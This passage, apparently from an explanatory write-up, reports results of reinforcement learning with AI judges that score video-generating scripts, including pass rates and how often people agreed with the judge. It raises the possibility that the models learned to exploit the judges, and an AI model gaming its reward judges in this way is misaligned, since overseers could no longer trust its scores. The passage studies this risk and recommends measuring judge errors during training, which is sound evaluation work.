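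The larger model improved too, and not only because more of its scripts ran. Among the cases where it produced a playable video at every stage, the judge passed 24% after fine-tuning and 44% after reinforcement learning. People agreed with the judge on 86.9% of this model's results after reinforcement learning, but the researchers didn't measure agreement before it, so we can't tell whether agreement changed.

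The experiment doesn't rule out that either model learned to exploit the judges in a small share of cases, or that it would do so in longer training. The human check covered the evaluation judge's verdicts, so it doesn't show how often the three training judges rewarded a failing script. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a judge's errors on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, because those errors can change as the model improves.
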